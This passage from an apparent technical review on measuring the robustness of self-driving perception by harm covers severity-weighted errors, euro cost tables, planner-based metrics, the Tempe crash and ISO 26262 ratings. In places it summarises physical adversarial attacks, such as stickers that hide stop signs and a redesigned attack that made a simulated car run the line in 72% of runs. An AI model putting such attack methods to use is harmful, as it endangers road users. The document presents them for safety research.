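The choice of 10 points for a level 2 error is arbitrary, but it does not affect this ranking. EfficientNetB0 misreads 82 more images than VGG16 but makes 77 fewer level 2 errors and 25 fewer level 1 errors. It is therefore safer under any weights that increase with level and give level 0 errors zero weight. Even if level 0 errors counted as much as level 1 errors, EfficientNetB0 would still be safer if a level 2 error counted more than about 2.07 times as much. The ranking is the same with a budget of 0.05, where VGG16 makes 310 level 2 errors and EfficientNetB0 makes 169.

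The ranking is more sensitive to the grades themselves. VGG16 has 795 more penalty points than EfficientNetB0, and moving an error from level 0 (harmless) to level 2 adds 10 points. VGG16 would be the safer network if EfficientNetB0 had at least 80 more errors than VGG16 that were graded level 0 but belong at level 2. This could happen if a frequent confusion has the wrong grade, since EfficientNetB0 makes 184 more level 0 errors than VGG16.

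### A ranking that depends on the weights

On the Saudi signs, the two networks swap roles. Latif, Alghazo and colleagues (2020), in *ArTS*, photographed signs of 24 classes in three cities and added altered copies of the photographs. The enlarged test set has 10,878 images, so half of it is 5,439. On clean images, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 have the same safety score, 99.65%, with 19 level 1 errors each and none at level 2. PGD with a budget of 0.03 separates them:

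| Network | Robust accuracy | Level 1 errors | Level 2 errors | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 90.24% | 238 | 26 | 91.60% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 92.14% | 220 | 40 | 89.76% |

EfficientNetB0 is now more accurate but has the lower safety score. This time neither network has fewer errors at both harmful levels, so the weights matter. If a level 2 error counts as much as w level 1 errors, VGG16 is safer when

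26w + 238 < 40w + 220

which means that w must be greater than 18/14, or about 1.29. Most people would probably accept that a possible serious accident is at least that much worse than a minor effect. With a budget of 0.05, however, VGG16 makes 257 level 1 and 29 level 2 errors, against 212 and 42 for EfficientNetB0, and the threshold rises to 3.46. Someone who sets w at 3 would therefore prefer VGG16 at the smaller budget and EfficientNetB0 at the larger one.

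The difference of 14 level 2 errors is also weak evidence. Latif and colleagues set aside only 518 real photographs for testing, and the 10,878 test images apparently include 21 versions of each, since 10,878 is exactly 21 times 518. EfficientNetB0 could account for the whole difference by misclassifying most versions of two photographs.

### Attacks that did not aim for severe errors

The level 2 counts measure how often an attacker would cause a severe error by accident, because neither attack in these tests targeted dangerous confusions. Ma and colleagues' attack, which targeted distant classes, found many errors that untargeted PGD had missed, and a targeted attack could also find more errors here. An attacker who wants a crash would try the level 2 targets for each sign, and EfficientNetB0 might not still rank first under that attack.

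Such attacks are realistic. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tests attacks that try to make a classifier read speed-limit signs as the lowest or highest limit, or a stop sign as a speed limit.

The attacks also seem weak as untargeted attacks. On ArTS, EfficientNetB0 was slightly more accurate with a budget of 0.05 (92.21%) than with 0.03 (92.14%). Every perturbation allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05, so an attack that always found the worst perturbation could not produce this result. On GTSRB, the networks still classified about half of the signs correctly at 0.03. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget is close to the 8/255 at which Ma and colleagues' PGD made an undefended CIFAR-10 network misclassify every image. The true robust accuracies are therefore probably lower than reported, and the numbers of severe errors higher.

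### Letting three networks vote

Gao and colleagues mainly propose running all three networks and letting them vote. In a hard vote, each network contributes one label. In a soft vote, the system adds the networks' probabilities for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. Either kind of vote can be weighted, with each network's weight inversely proportional to its risk on the half of the test set not used for evaluation. In their first experiment, the weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0. They also asked GPT-4o, a language model, to suggest weights, and it gave 0.206, 0.375 and 0.419.

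These are the results on GTSRB under PGD with a budget of 0.03:

| Voting rule | Robust accuracy | Level 1 errors | Level 2 errors | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 61.74% | 1,646 | 338 | 55.68% |
| Hard, GPT-4o's weights | 60.90% | 1,353 | 63 | 76.10% |
| Hard, safety weights | 60.74% | 1,343 | 62 | 76.29% |
| Soft, equal weights | 61.85% | 1,345 | 66 | 75.90% |
| Soft, safety weights | 62.20% | 1,308 | 48 | 77.93% |

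The five rules differ by less than 1.5 points in robust accuracy, but the majority vote makes at least five times as many level 2 errors as any other rule. This is probably because it uses AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagree, and AlexNet is the least safe of them. With GPT-4o's weights, any two networks that agree also outvote the third, but EfficientNetB0 decides when all three disagree. If the attack test used the weights from the first experiment, the two rules differ only in this tie-breaker, and using AlexNet instead of EfficientNetB0 gains about 53 correct answers but adds 275 level 2 errors.

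*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* concludes that voting makes the system markedly more robust than a single network, but the comparison is unclear because the PGD tests of the two must have used different attacked images. With a weight of 0.573, EfficientNetB0 outvotes the other two networks together, so the hard vote with safety weights always gives EfficientNetB0's answer. The vote and EfficientNetB0 alone have identical results on clean images, but under PGD the vote makes 62 level 2 errors and EfficientNetB0 alone makes 118. The paper does not say which network the attack on the voting system targeted.

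Comparing the soft vote with the hard vote, which stands in for EfficientNetB0 on the same images, gives a fairer estimate of the benefit. The soft vote with safety weights reduces level 2 errors from 62 to 48 on GTSRB, where it also raises robust accuracy by about 1.5 points, and from 49 to 15 on ArTS. Voting seems to help, but an attacker who knows about all three networks could attack their combined output, which would be a harder test.

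### Costs from fines and damage

Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, measure the harm of a confusion in euros. They merged published estimates of what traffic violations cost, including fines and vehicle damage, into a table for ten types of GTSRB sign. The car uses these costs to choose its answer:

1. Collect the network's outputs for several images of the sign over a short time.
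2. Fit a probability distribution to them and estimate how likely each type of sign is to come out on top.
3. For each possible answer, work out the average cost of the worst 10% of cases.
4. Pick the answer for which this average is lowest, and act on it once a running average of the risk falls below a chosen limit.

Suppose the sign has a 90% probability of being a speed limit, 8% of being a stop sign and 2% of being a construction sign. If the car answers "speed limit", the worst 10% of cases are the stop sign, which costs €135,000, and the construction sign, which costs €102,000. The average cost of these cases is €128,400. If the car answers "stop", the worst 10% are all speed limits, which cost €103,000 each. The average for "construction" is €121,000, so "stop" is the best answer by this measure. Karthik and colleagues' rule, which minimises the average cost over all cases, would choose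 "speed limit".

The car does not yet act on its answer, because €103,000 is far above the €10,000 limit used in the main examples. If a stop sign were the only alternative, the car could act on "speed limit" only once the probability of a stop sign stayed below about 0.74%.

In tests with noisy or blurred images, this method chose the right action, such as slowing down, nearly 20% more often than taking the most probable label. The noise was random, so the result does not measure robustness to an attacker.

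The euro table agrees only partly with the severity levels:

| True sign | Read as | Severity level | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | No entry | 0 | €96,000 |
| Stop | Construction | 1 | €110,000 |
| Stop | Speed limit | 2 | €135,000 |
| No entry | Stop | 0 | €99,500 |
| No entry | Construction | 1 | €117,000 |
| No entry | Speed limit | 2 | €117,000 |
| Speed limit | Construction | 1 | €121,000 |
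| Speed limit | No entry | 2 | €103,000 |
| Speed limit | Stop | 2 | €103,000 |

For true stop signs, the order is the same. For true speed limits it is reversed, and reading one as "stop" costs less than reading it as "construction". Liu and colleagues contradict their own table when they describe "stop" as the costlier error in their text. Swapping the table's rows and columns would make the text correct, with costs of €135,000 for "stop" and €102,000 for "construction". But the simulations fit the table as labelled, where "construction" has the lowest maximum cost of the ten possible answers. The method tends to give that answer for very blurred images, so the mistake is more likely to be in the text. The table also treats all speed limits as one type of sign, so it has no cost for reading 30 as 80.

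The two systems disagree most about mild errors. For a stop sign, a level 2 error costs only 1.4 times as much in euros as a level 0 error, whereas Gao and colleagues give them 10 points and 0. This difference is enough to change which network looks safest. As a rough test, we can treat the three stop-sign costs of €96,000, €110,000 and €135,000 as typical of levels 0, 1 and 2, and apply them to the GTSRB errors under PGD with a budget of 0.03. The average cost per image is then about €46,100 for VGG16 and €46,800 for EfficientNetB0. VGG16 is slightly ahead, as it is on robust accuracy, because its 82 fewer errors now outweigh its 77 additional severe ones.

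## Judging a perception error by what the vehicle then does

Gao and colleagues, who use severity levels, and Liu and colleagues, who use costs in euros, disagree about how much a misread sign matters, but both assign each confusion one fixed value. The harm also depends on how fast the car is going, what is in front of it and how long the error lasts. An alternative is to run the car's planning software on both the correct and the mistaken perception and compare the resulting plans.

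### A distance that runs through the planner

A typical self-driving system works in stages. A detector finds objects in camera images or other sensor readings, and a tracker links detections of the same object over time. A planner then chooses a path and speed for the next few seconds, and a controller steers, accelerates and brakes to follow the plan.

Let o be the list of objects that the perception stage reports, and o′ the list it reports after a change to its input. If π is the planner and c is the context (the car's speed, the map and the state of the road), the distance between the two lists is

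D(o, o′) = d(π(o, c), π(o′, c))

where d compares two plans, for example by the largest gap in metres between them over the next three seconds. The system is (ε, δ)-robust in this sense if no permitted change to the input moves the plan by more than δ.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h misreads a 30 sign as 50. On an empty road, it accelerates at 2 m/s², and after three seconds it is about 9 metres ahead of where it should be. In a traffic jam, the car in front sets the speed, so both readings produce the same plan and the distance between the plans is 0. A table of distances between labels has only one entry for reading 30 as 50, so it gives both situations the same value.

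In a fixed context, D is d applied to plans, so it obeys the triangle inequality whenever d does, and proofs that add up distances can use it. Different perceptions that lead to the same plan are at distance 0, so D is a pseudometric rather than a metric. However, D measures how much the plan changes, which is not the same as harm.

Speed matters even more when an error delays braking. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calculate the stopping distance in metres as

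s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. With a reaction time of one second on dry asphalt (f = 0.75), a car needs 3.3 metres to stop from 10 km/h and 56 metres from 80 km/h.

Suppose the perception software mistakes a person in the lane for a drifting plastic bag and corrects the label when the car is 20 metres away. The car stops well short of the person at 10 km/h but hits them at 80 km/h. The road surface can make a similar difference. At 30 mph, the stopping distance is 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25.

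### Comparing planned paths

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, used a planner to score object detectors. Their measure, planning KL-divergence (PKL), works as follows:

1. Train a neural network on recorded traffic to predict where a car will go, given the map and the positions of surrounding objects over the previous two seconds.
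2. Give this network the true objects in a new scene. For each quarter of a second over about the next four seconds, it produces a heat map with a probability for each of about 66,000 squares of road, each 30 cm wide.
3. Give it the objects that the detector reported, and get a second set of heat maps.
4. Compare each pair of heat maps using the KL divergence, and add up the results.

If P(i) is the probability of square i given the true objects and Q(i) its probability given the detected ones, the KL divergence is

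Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i))

A perfect detector scores 0. Suppose the vehicle can end up in only two squares, one if it keeps driving and one if it stops. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 given the true objects, and 0.5 each given the detected objects, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two perceptions gives 0.51, so PKL is not symmetric and therefore not a metric.

The KL divergence also ignores how far apart the squares are. Moving all the probability from one square to its neighbour counts as much as moving it 30 metres away. The network's heat maps usually spread probability over several squares, which reduces this problem, but measuring the difference in metres would avoid it.

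PKL compares the detector's output with the true objects. To test robustness against an attack, one could instead compare the plans for the clean and attacked images.

Philion and colleagues tested PKL on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. When they removed five vehicles from each scene, PKL penalised the omission more if the vehicles were close or fast. The benchmark's usual score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), stayed roughly the same. One leading detector got its worst PKL score when it reported a phantom vehicle directly in front of the car, which made the planner predict a stop. It got its best score when it reported several people who were not there, because the car was waiting at a traffic light and the false detections did not affect the plan.

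Philion and colleagues surveyed people on which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous. Of the 730 responses, 79% agreed with PKL and 21% with NDS. The researchers had picked the 75 scenes because the two measures disagreed about them, so these figures don't measure how often PKL and NDS disagree. Some comments suggested that respondents had misunderstood the task.

The planner was only moderately accurate. Its most likely square was correct 19% of the time and was 1.27 metres from the car's true position on average. Its predictions, which covered a few seconds, also ignored other road users' reactions to the car, so PKL cannot account for a crash caused by another driver swerving.

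Another limitation is that this planner receives no class labels. Its input has eight layers, three for the map and five for the positions of objects at different times. If a detector mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist but draws the box correctly, PKL is 0. The same mistake might matter a great deal with a planner that uses labels.

### When a changed plan does little harm

A perception error that changes a car's plan more isn't necessarily more harmful. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, give the example of a car that makes a wide detour around a traffic cone that isn't there. The plan changes a lot, but the only harm is a longer path. If the car misjudges the position of a real cone and steers only slightly to one side, its plan hardly changes, but it may hit the cone.

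Their measure, named TIP after the paper's title, looks at how the planner weighs its options. Many planners give each possible action a utility, a number that combines goals such as safety, comfort and progress, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Let a\* be the best action given the true objects. For every alternative a, TIP calculates how much the perception error changes the advantage of a\* over a:

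change(a) = [U(a\*) − U(a)] with the perceived objects − [U(a\*) − U(a)] with the true objects

Here U is the expected utility. The TIP score is the lowest of these changes, so it measures the largest loss of support for the right action.

Li and Yang illustrate the idea with a car 2 metres wide on a road 6 metres wide. Hitting a cone has a utility of −10, braking hard −5, and driving past safely 0. The cone is actually near the left edge, so driving on has a utility 5 higher than braking. The perception software places the cone 2 metres further right, in the car's path, which makes the utility of driving on appear 5 lower than that of braking. The car brakes unnecessarily, and the score is −10. If the software had instead placed the cone at the right edge, 5 metres from its true position, the score would have been 0.

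The score also gives an upper limit on the harm an error can do. Suppose an error makes the car choose action b instead of a\*. With the perceived objects, a\* has no advantage over b, so the error has removed any advantage a\* had with the true objects. That advantage can be no larger than the size of the score, so b is worse than a\* by at most that amount. In the cone example, the score is −10 and braking is worse by 5, which is within the limit of 10. The limit holds only if the planner's utilities correctly express the harm and the planner considers both actions.

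The same missed object can matter more for one car than for another. Li and Yang tested two cars moving at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). The first braked gently and needed about 30 metres to stop, while the second needed about 20. When the perception software missed a stationary obstacle, the first car's TIP score was worst if the obstacle was 30 metres away, because the car could have stopped just in time if the software had detected it. At 20 metres, the car would have hit the obstacle even with perfect perception. PKL scores were worse the closer the missed obstacle was. Braking before an unavoidable collision still reduces the impact, so a safety evaluation should use utilities that depend on impact speed.

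Li and Yang showed ten drivers pairs of scenes with real perception errors and asked which error in each pair was worse. The drivers agreed with TIP in 61% of the cases where it disagreed with PKL, and in 82% of the cases where it disagreed with NDS. This is moderate evidence that TIP fits people's judgements better than PKL does, but neither study checked its measure against real crashes.

Planner-based scores can also change which version of a detector looks best. During training, the detector's NDS tended to improve until the 15th and last pass through the data, but PKL and TIP hardly improved after the 7th. In one scene, a phantom object changed the planned path only slightly, so PKL was low, but it caused braking with a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 76 m/s³, compared with a typical limit of about 1 m/s³. TIP reflected the harsh braking.

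### Attacks on stop signs in a full driving system

Researchers have printed stickers and posters that make detectors overlook stop signs. They usually measure success as the share of video frames in which the detector misses the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether a car would then fail to stop. They combined real video with simulation:

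1. They printed full-size stop signs with three published attacks, and placed them beside a real road.
2. They filmed the signs from the driving lane at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and ran four detectors on the videos, in five pairings of attack and detector.
3. For each of nine distance ranges, they recorded how often the detector found the sign.
4. In a driving simulator, they removed the sign from the detector's output at random, at the rates they had measured. A tracker, a planner and controllers, some of them from widely used driving software, then drove the car.
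5. They ran each combination ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph and counted how often the car crossed the stop line.

The attacks hid the sign 45% of the time on average, and the most successful one 71% of the time, but the car never crossed the line in the simulator.

The main reason is that the attacks worked best at long range. For example, a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres away, the YOLOv3 detector still found the attacked sign in 90% of frames, so the tracker had registered it before the car had to brake.

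The success rates also include frames in which the detector would have missed the sign anyway. The attack with the 71% rate targeted YOLOv2, an older detector that never found even a normal stop sign beyond 20 metres. By the same calculation, a normal sign would have a "success rate" of 66%. Between 10 and 15 metres, YOLOv2 found the attacked sign slightly more often than the normal one.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances at which a missed sign can still prevent the car from stopping in time, and to match the apparent sizes of the sign to what a moving camera records. The table shows how often the detectors missed the sign, both over all distances and within this critical range, and how often the redesigned attacks made the car cross the line. The original attacks caused no violations in any of these cases.

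| Detector | Missed overall, original → redesigned | Missed in critical range, original → redesigned | Violations with redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The average violation rate rose from 0% to 72%, which the paper reports as an increase of around 70%. Either change alone raised it to less than 30%. The 10% figure comes from a version with an extra adjustment, without which the car always stopped.

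The original result of no violations depends on how hard the car can brake. Wang and colleagues tested the original attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with other trackers and braking limits. It caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s², but with a limit of 3.4 m/s² the car crossed the line in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker. The redesigned attack succeeded in about 98% of runs across all these settings.

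The number of runs is also small. Even if a car stops in all ten, the true violation rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The table omits three combinations of detector and speed because Wang and colleagues included only those in which the car always stopped without an attack. These omissions are hard to reconcile with their first experiment, in which they report no violations without an attack at any speed.

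When the pedestrian wore a printed T-shirt from earlier research that hides its wearer from detectors, the car already hit them in 47% of runs, and a redesigned shirt raised this to 82%. With the original shirt, the collision rate rose sharply with speed even though the detection rates stayed the same. Averaged over three detectors, it was 7% at 25 mph, 53% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph.

### Signs that a car remembers

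Much of the same team later tested cars on the market. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four car models from best-selling brands in the United States. They had no access to the cars' software, so they created the attacks using publicly available detectors.

The attack had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. This low average does not mean that every car is safe, because some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car. One of these had a success rate below 20% in its original paper when transferred to an unfamiliar detector.

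The tests suggest that once one of these cars recognises a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it no longer needs them, for example because it has driven past. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds of losing sight of it.

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has n separate chances to recognise a sign, and an attack succeeds with probability p each time, independently. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, which has a probability of pⁿ. To make the car register a false sign, it only has to succeed once:

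1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 chances, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of hiding it throughout. An attack that creates a false sign 10% of the time has an 88% chance of getting it into memory. A measure based on single frames would rank the hiding attack far higher.

When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some published attacks fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. In the commercial tests, an attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign to the driver, so the tests measured what the car recognised, not whether it would have braked.

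### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had attacked the car's sensors. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed how the software labelled her and predicted her path:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
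| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

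The sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted where each vehicle or bicycle would go from its previous positions and a likely goal, such as following its lane. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its previous positions. Her label changed repeatedly, so the software kept losing the positions that showed her walking steadily across the road.

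A table that grades confusions between labels would probably count mistaking a person pushing a bicycle for a cyclist as a mild error, since a car should avoid both. Here the mistake was serious because the software predicted that a cyclist would ride along the lane. Repeated switching between labels made it worse, which the table cannot represent because it grades one confusion at a time.

Some planner-based measures would also have missed the problem. The version of PKL that Philion and colleagues tested does not use labels, so switching them would not have changed the score. A robustness test that compares the plans for a clean and a perturbed input would not have flagged the original error, because the clean input already led to the wrong plan. An evaluator could have detected it only by running the car's own prediction software on the whole sequence and comparing the result with the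 woman's true path.

When the software first labelled the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away. It needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the software's limits of 7 m/s² for braking and 5 m/s³ for jerk, so it could still have stopped just in time if the software had predicted her path correctly and reacted at once.

It is unclear how much keeping her previous positions would have helped by itself. At 3.9 seconds, the label had been stable long enough for the software to use some tracking history, but it still predicted that she would move along the lane. The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber later changed both features, among others, and replayed the sensor data in a simulation. It reported that the new software would have recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact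 and braked in time. The replay does not isolate the effect of any one change.

Other decisions contributed to the crash. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if this would lessen a collision but not prevent it, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

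### System-level tests since 2025

Newer test frameworks examine both the perception software and the driving that results. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) present one in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*. It includes attacks on images, printed attacks, bad weather, sensor faults and dangerous behaviour by other road users. By their count, only two of eight earlier platforms tested both perception and the planning and control of the car.

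Frameworks that evaluate the whole system can measure safety by collisions, function by how much of the route the car completes, and driving etiquette by how smoothly it accelerates. Together, these measures help reveal cars that appear robust only because they are too cautious. A car that stops at every doubtful object may avoid all collisions but fail to complete its route.

Vassilev and colleagues use a simpler approach that doesn't require a planner. They run a group of current detectors on images of a stop sign and average their confidence. The average has to reach a chosen threshold before the car is within its stopping distance of the sign. They also measure how much the detectors disagree, as a rough guide to how uncertain the result is.

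The tests ran mainly in CARLA, a driving simulator, with recordings from a real car as a check. Poor visibility from fog or a low sun affected the detectors most, and combining bad weather with a partly covered sign made detection worse. All the conditions had a greater effect at longer distances, which is a particular problem on wet roads and at high speed, where the car has to detect the sign from further away.

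A stopping distance is easier to interpret than a KL divergence, and anyone can recalculate it for another speed or road surface. But it applies only when the right response is to stop. It also cannot show whether a particular car would brake, and the average over several detectors may differ from the output of the one detector a car uses.

### One planner and one simulator

Faults in the planner distort a planner-based distance. If a planner ignores cyclists, for example, failing to detect one adds nothing to the distance. A score may also change when a manufacturer updates its planner, even if the perception software stays the same. Li and Yang accept that results apply only to the planner that produced them, and say that evaluators should verify the planner thoroughly before using it. This dependence can be useful to a manufacturer, which needs to know how errors affect its own car. In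 a public comparison of detectors, it would be safer to use several planners and report each detector's worst result.

Simulators raise a similar problem. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier studies found a close match between their simulator and real driving. They measured the detection rates on real video, but removed detections independently in each frame. Real failures probably span several consecutive frames, because neighbouring frames show the sign from almost the same angle and distance.

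This matters because a tracker deletes an object only after the detector has missed it for several frames in a row. Suppose the limit is six frames and the detector misses the sign 60% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in six particular frames is under 5%, but if they come in long runs, it could approach 60%. The simulation may therefore have underestimated how often the original attacks would make a real car run a stop sign. Replaying the videos with the detector's failures in their original order would be a better test.

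The commercial tests support the conclusion that a high failure rate in single frames often has little effect on the whole system. They don't confirm the simulated violation rates, because the tests used different attacks, cars and measures of success from the simulations. Real crashes, such as the one in Tempe, are the most realistic evidence, but they are rare and usually have several causes.

### Guarantees for a whole drive

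Tests like these can find failures but cannot rule them out. Wang and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how well defences with theoretical guarantees protect a full driving system.

In principle, Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing could certify a planner-based distance for a single image, since it needs only a distance between outputs. But it usually runs the model about a million times per input, and a car's camera may take 20 images a second. In their experiments, each certificate also had up to a 1% chance of being wrong. Over the 100 images in a five-second approach to a stop sign, those chances could add up to 100%, leaving no guarantee for the whole approach. Stricter confidence limits would solve this problem, but not that of computing time. The method also covers small changes spread over an image, but not a sticker that completely changes part of it.

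Certifying each recorded image separately is also not enough for a whole drive, because the car's actions affect the images its camera captures next. If an attack makes the car brake slightly later, every following image differs from the recording. A guarantee for the whole drive would have to cover all positions and speeds the car could reach.

A car's memory can reduce the proof needed to rule out some simple failures. If a car stores a stop sign after recognising it once and always acts on what it has stored, a single certified detection before the braking point is enough to show that an attacker cannot hide the sign. Ruling out a false stop sign is harder, because the proof would have to cover every image in which one could appear.

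## Who sets the distance, and what happens when it is wrong

Even a planner-based distance depends on somebody's judgement of harm, because somebody has to choose the planner's goals and the tolerance δ. The argument for measuring robustness by harm at all, much of which comes from Zhang and Evans, runs as follows:

1. Some confusions do more harm than others.
2. People can state these differences in advance.
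3. Robustness is limited, so it should go where harm is greatest.
4. Developers should therefore measure robustness by harm and train for it.

Few people dispute that some classification errors do more harm than others. Zhang and Evans give the example of malware detection, where classifying a malicious program as benign is worse than the reverse. Measuring robustness by harm also requires that people can state how harmful the errors are. Training by harm makes sense only if, in addition, the model can't be made to resist every attack, since otherwise there would be no need to prioritize some errors over others.

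### Where the numbers come from

Researchers often choose the costs themselves. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that their image sets have no obvious cost matrix, and Xin and colleagues simply chose their ten-to-one ratio for skin lesions. Xin and colleagues' description of the skin images names dermatofibroma, a benign growth, as malignant and never mentions melanoma. The image counts suggest they meant melanoma, so this is probably an error in the text. If the labels had contained the same error, the certificates would have been for the wrong patients.

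Car makers have a formal procedure. ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning vehicle electronics, asks engineers to rate each hazardous event on three scales, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) summarises:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 (the driving situation almost never occurs) to E4 (it occurs very frequently).
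- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and rates how hard it is for an average driver to avoid the harm.

The sum of the three numbers determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, which has the strictest requirements, and sums of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. An event with a lower sum, or with a zero on any scale, gets no ASIL.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working classifier misreading a sign. Yan and Yin (2025) connect adversarial examples to this kind of hazard in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*. The standard offers little numerical guidance because, according to *Risk Management Core* (2023), it mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk.

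These ratings are hard to turn into an output distance because they apply to events in particular driving situations, while a cost matrix has only one entry per confusion. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,000 expert assessments of a single malfunction, unrequested drive force in a car. The ratings range from no ASIL to ASIL C, depending on speed, road and traffic.

Exposure is a sensible factor for random failures but a misleading one for attacks, because an attacker can wait for the rare situation in which an error is fatal. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that exposure is also ambiguous, since engineers can define it by how often a situation occurs or by how much operating time it takes up. For example, a car passes through junctions often but spends little time in them, so its exposure to junctions is high by the first definition and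 low by the second.

Controllability depends on who is driving. Suppose an error is rated S3 and E4, and an attentive driver can easily correct it (C1). The ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. In a car without a driver, the same classifier error is rated C3 for controllability, which raises the result to ASIL D.

The standard also ranks the levels without defining how much worse ASIL D is than ASIL A. Anyone who wants a distance between levels therefore has to choose the ratios themselves, as Gao and colleagues did when they assigned 0, 1 and 10 points to their severity levels.

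Costs in money, such as the euro table that Liu and colleagues used for traffic signs, have meaningful ratios. But fines and accident records describe the mistakes of human drivers, so they provide little information about mistakes people rarely make, such as reading a stop sign as a 120 limit. Costs also depend on whose harm is counted. Zhang and Evans define cost as the potential harm to whoever deploys the model, so a pedestrian's injury counts only to the extent that it hurts the company.

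### How far experts agree

ISO 26262 has no truly objective rating method and relies on the skill of experts, as *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains. Ratings vary between experts, and the same expert may rate an event differently another time.

In Wu and colleagues' study, two engineers agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague then settled the rest. That figure probably overstates how well experts agree when they make assessments from scratch, because the two had trained together on difficult cases and were reviewing existing assessments.

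Results from computer security vary more. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% and were within one level on 96.7%. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), raters answered detailed questions about each threat, and a formula turned their answers into a severity band. They reproduced the original rater's band in 111 of 120 cases, which suggests that breaking the judgement into smaller questions helps.

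A disagreement of one level can determine whether a confusion gets any protection. On Gao and colleagues' scale, lowering a confusion from level 1 to level 0 removes it from the harmful set.

Language models have so far been poor substitutes for experts in assigning ASILs. Wu and colleagues gave nine of them, including GPT-5.5, the same driving situations, and the best scored 0.261 on a measure that averages over the levels and is 1 for perfect answers. When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models gave no ASIL to 41.0% of the events that the experts had given one, compared with 14.9% otherwise. This is the worst kind of error in a cost matrix, because it marks a harmful event as harmless. Newer models may do better.

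### Does protecting one class weaken the others?

Robustness is scarce in practice. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison fails on about a quarter of the test images under attack. Zhang and Evans also cite a proof that for some input distributions, no classifier with a fixed error rate can be robust overall. But neither fact shows that protecting one class must weaken another.

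Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, provide more direct evidence. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an average robust accuracy of 48.8% across the ten classes, but its accuracy on cats, the weakest class, was more than 30 points lower. They tried to even out the classes by raising the weight of every class with below-average accuracy after each pass through the training data. Robust accuracy for cats rose by about 7 points, but the average fell to 40.2%, so the other nine classes lost about 10 points each on average.

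They also tested what happens when a single class matters most, this time with ordinary training and no attack:

| Training weight for cats | Accuracy on cats | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 92.9% | 93.9% |
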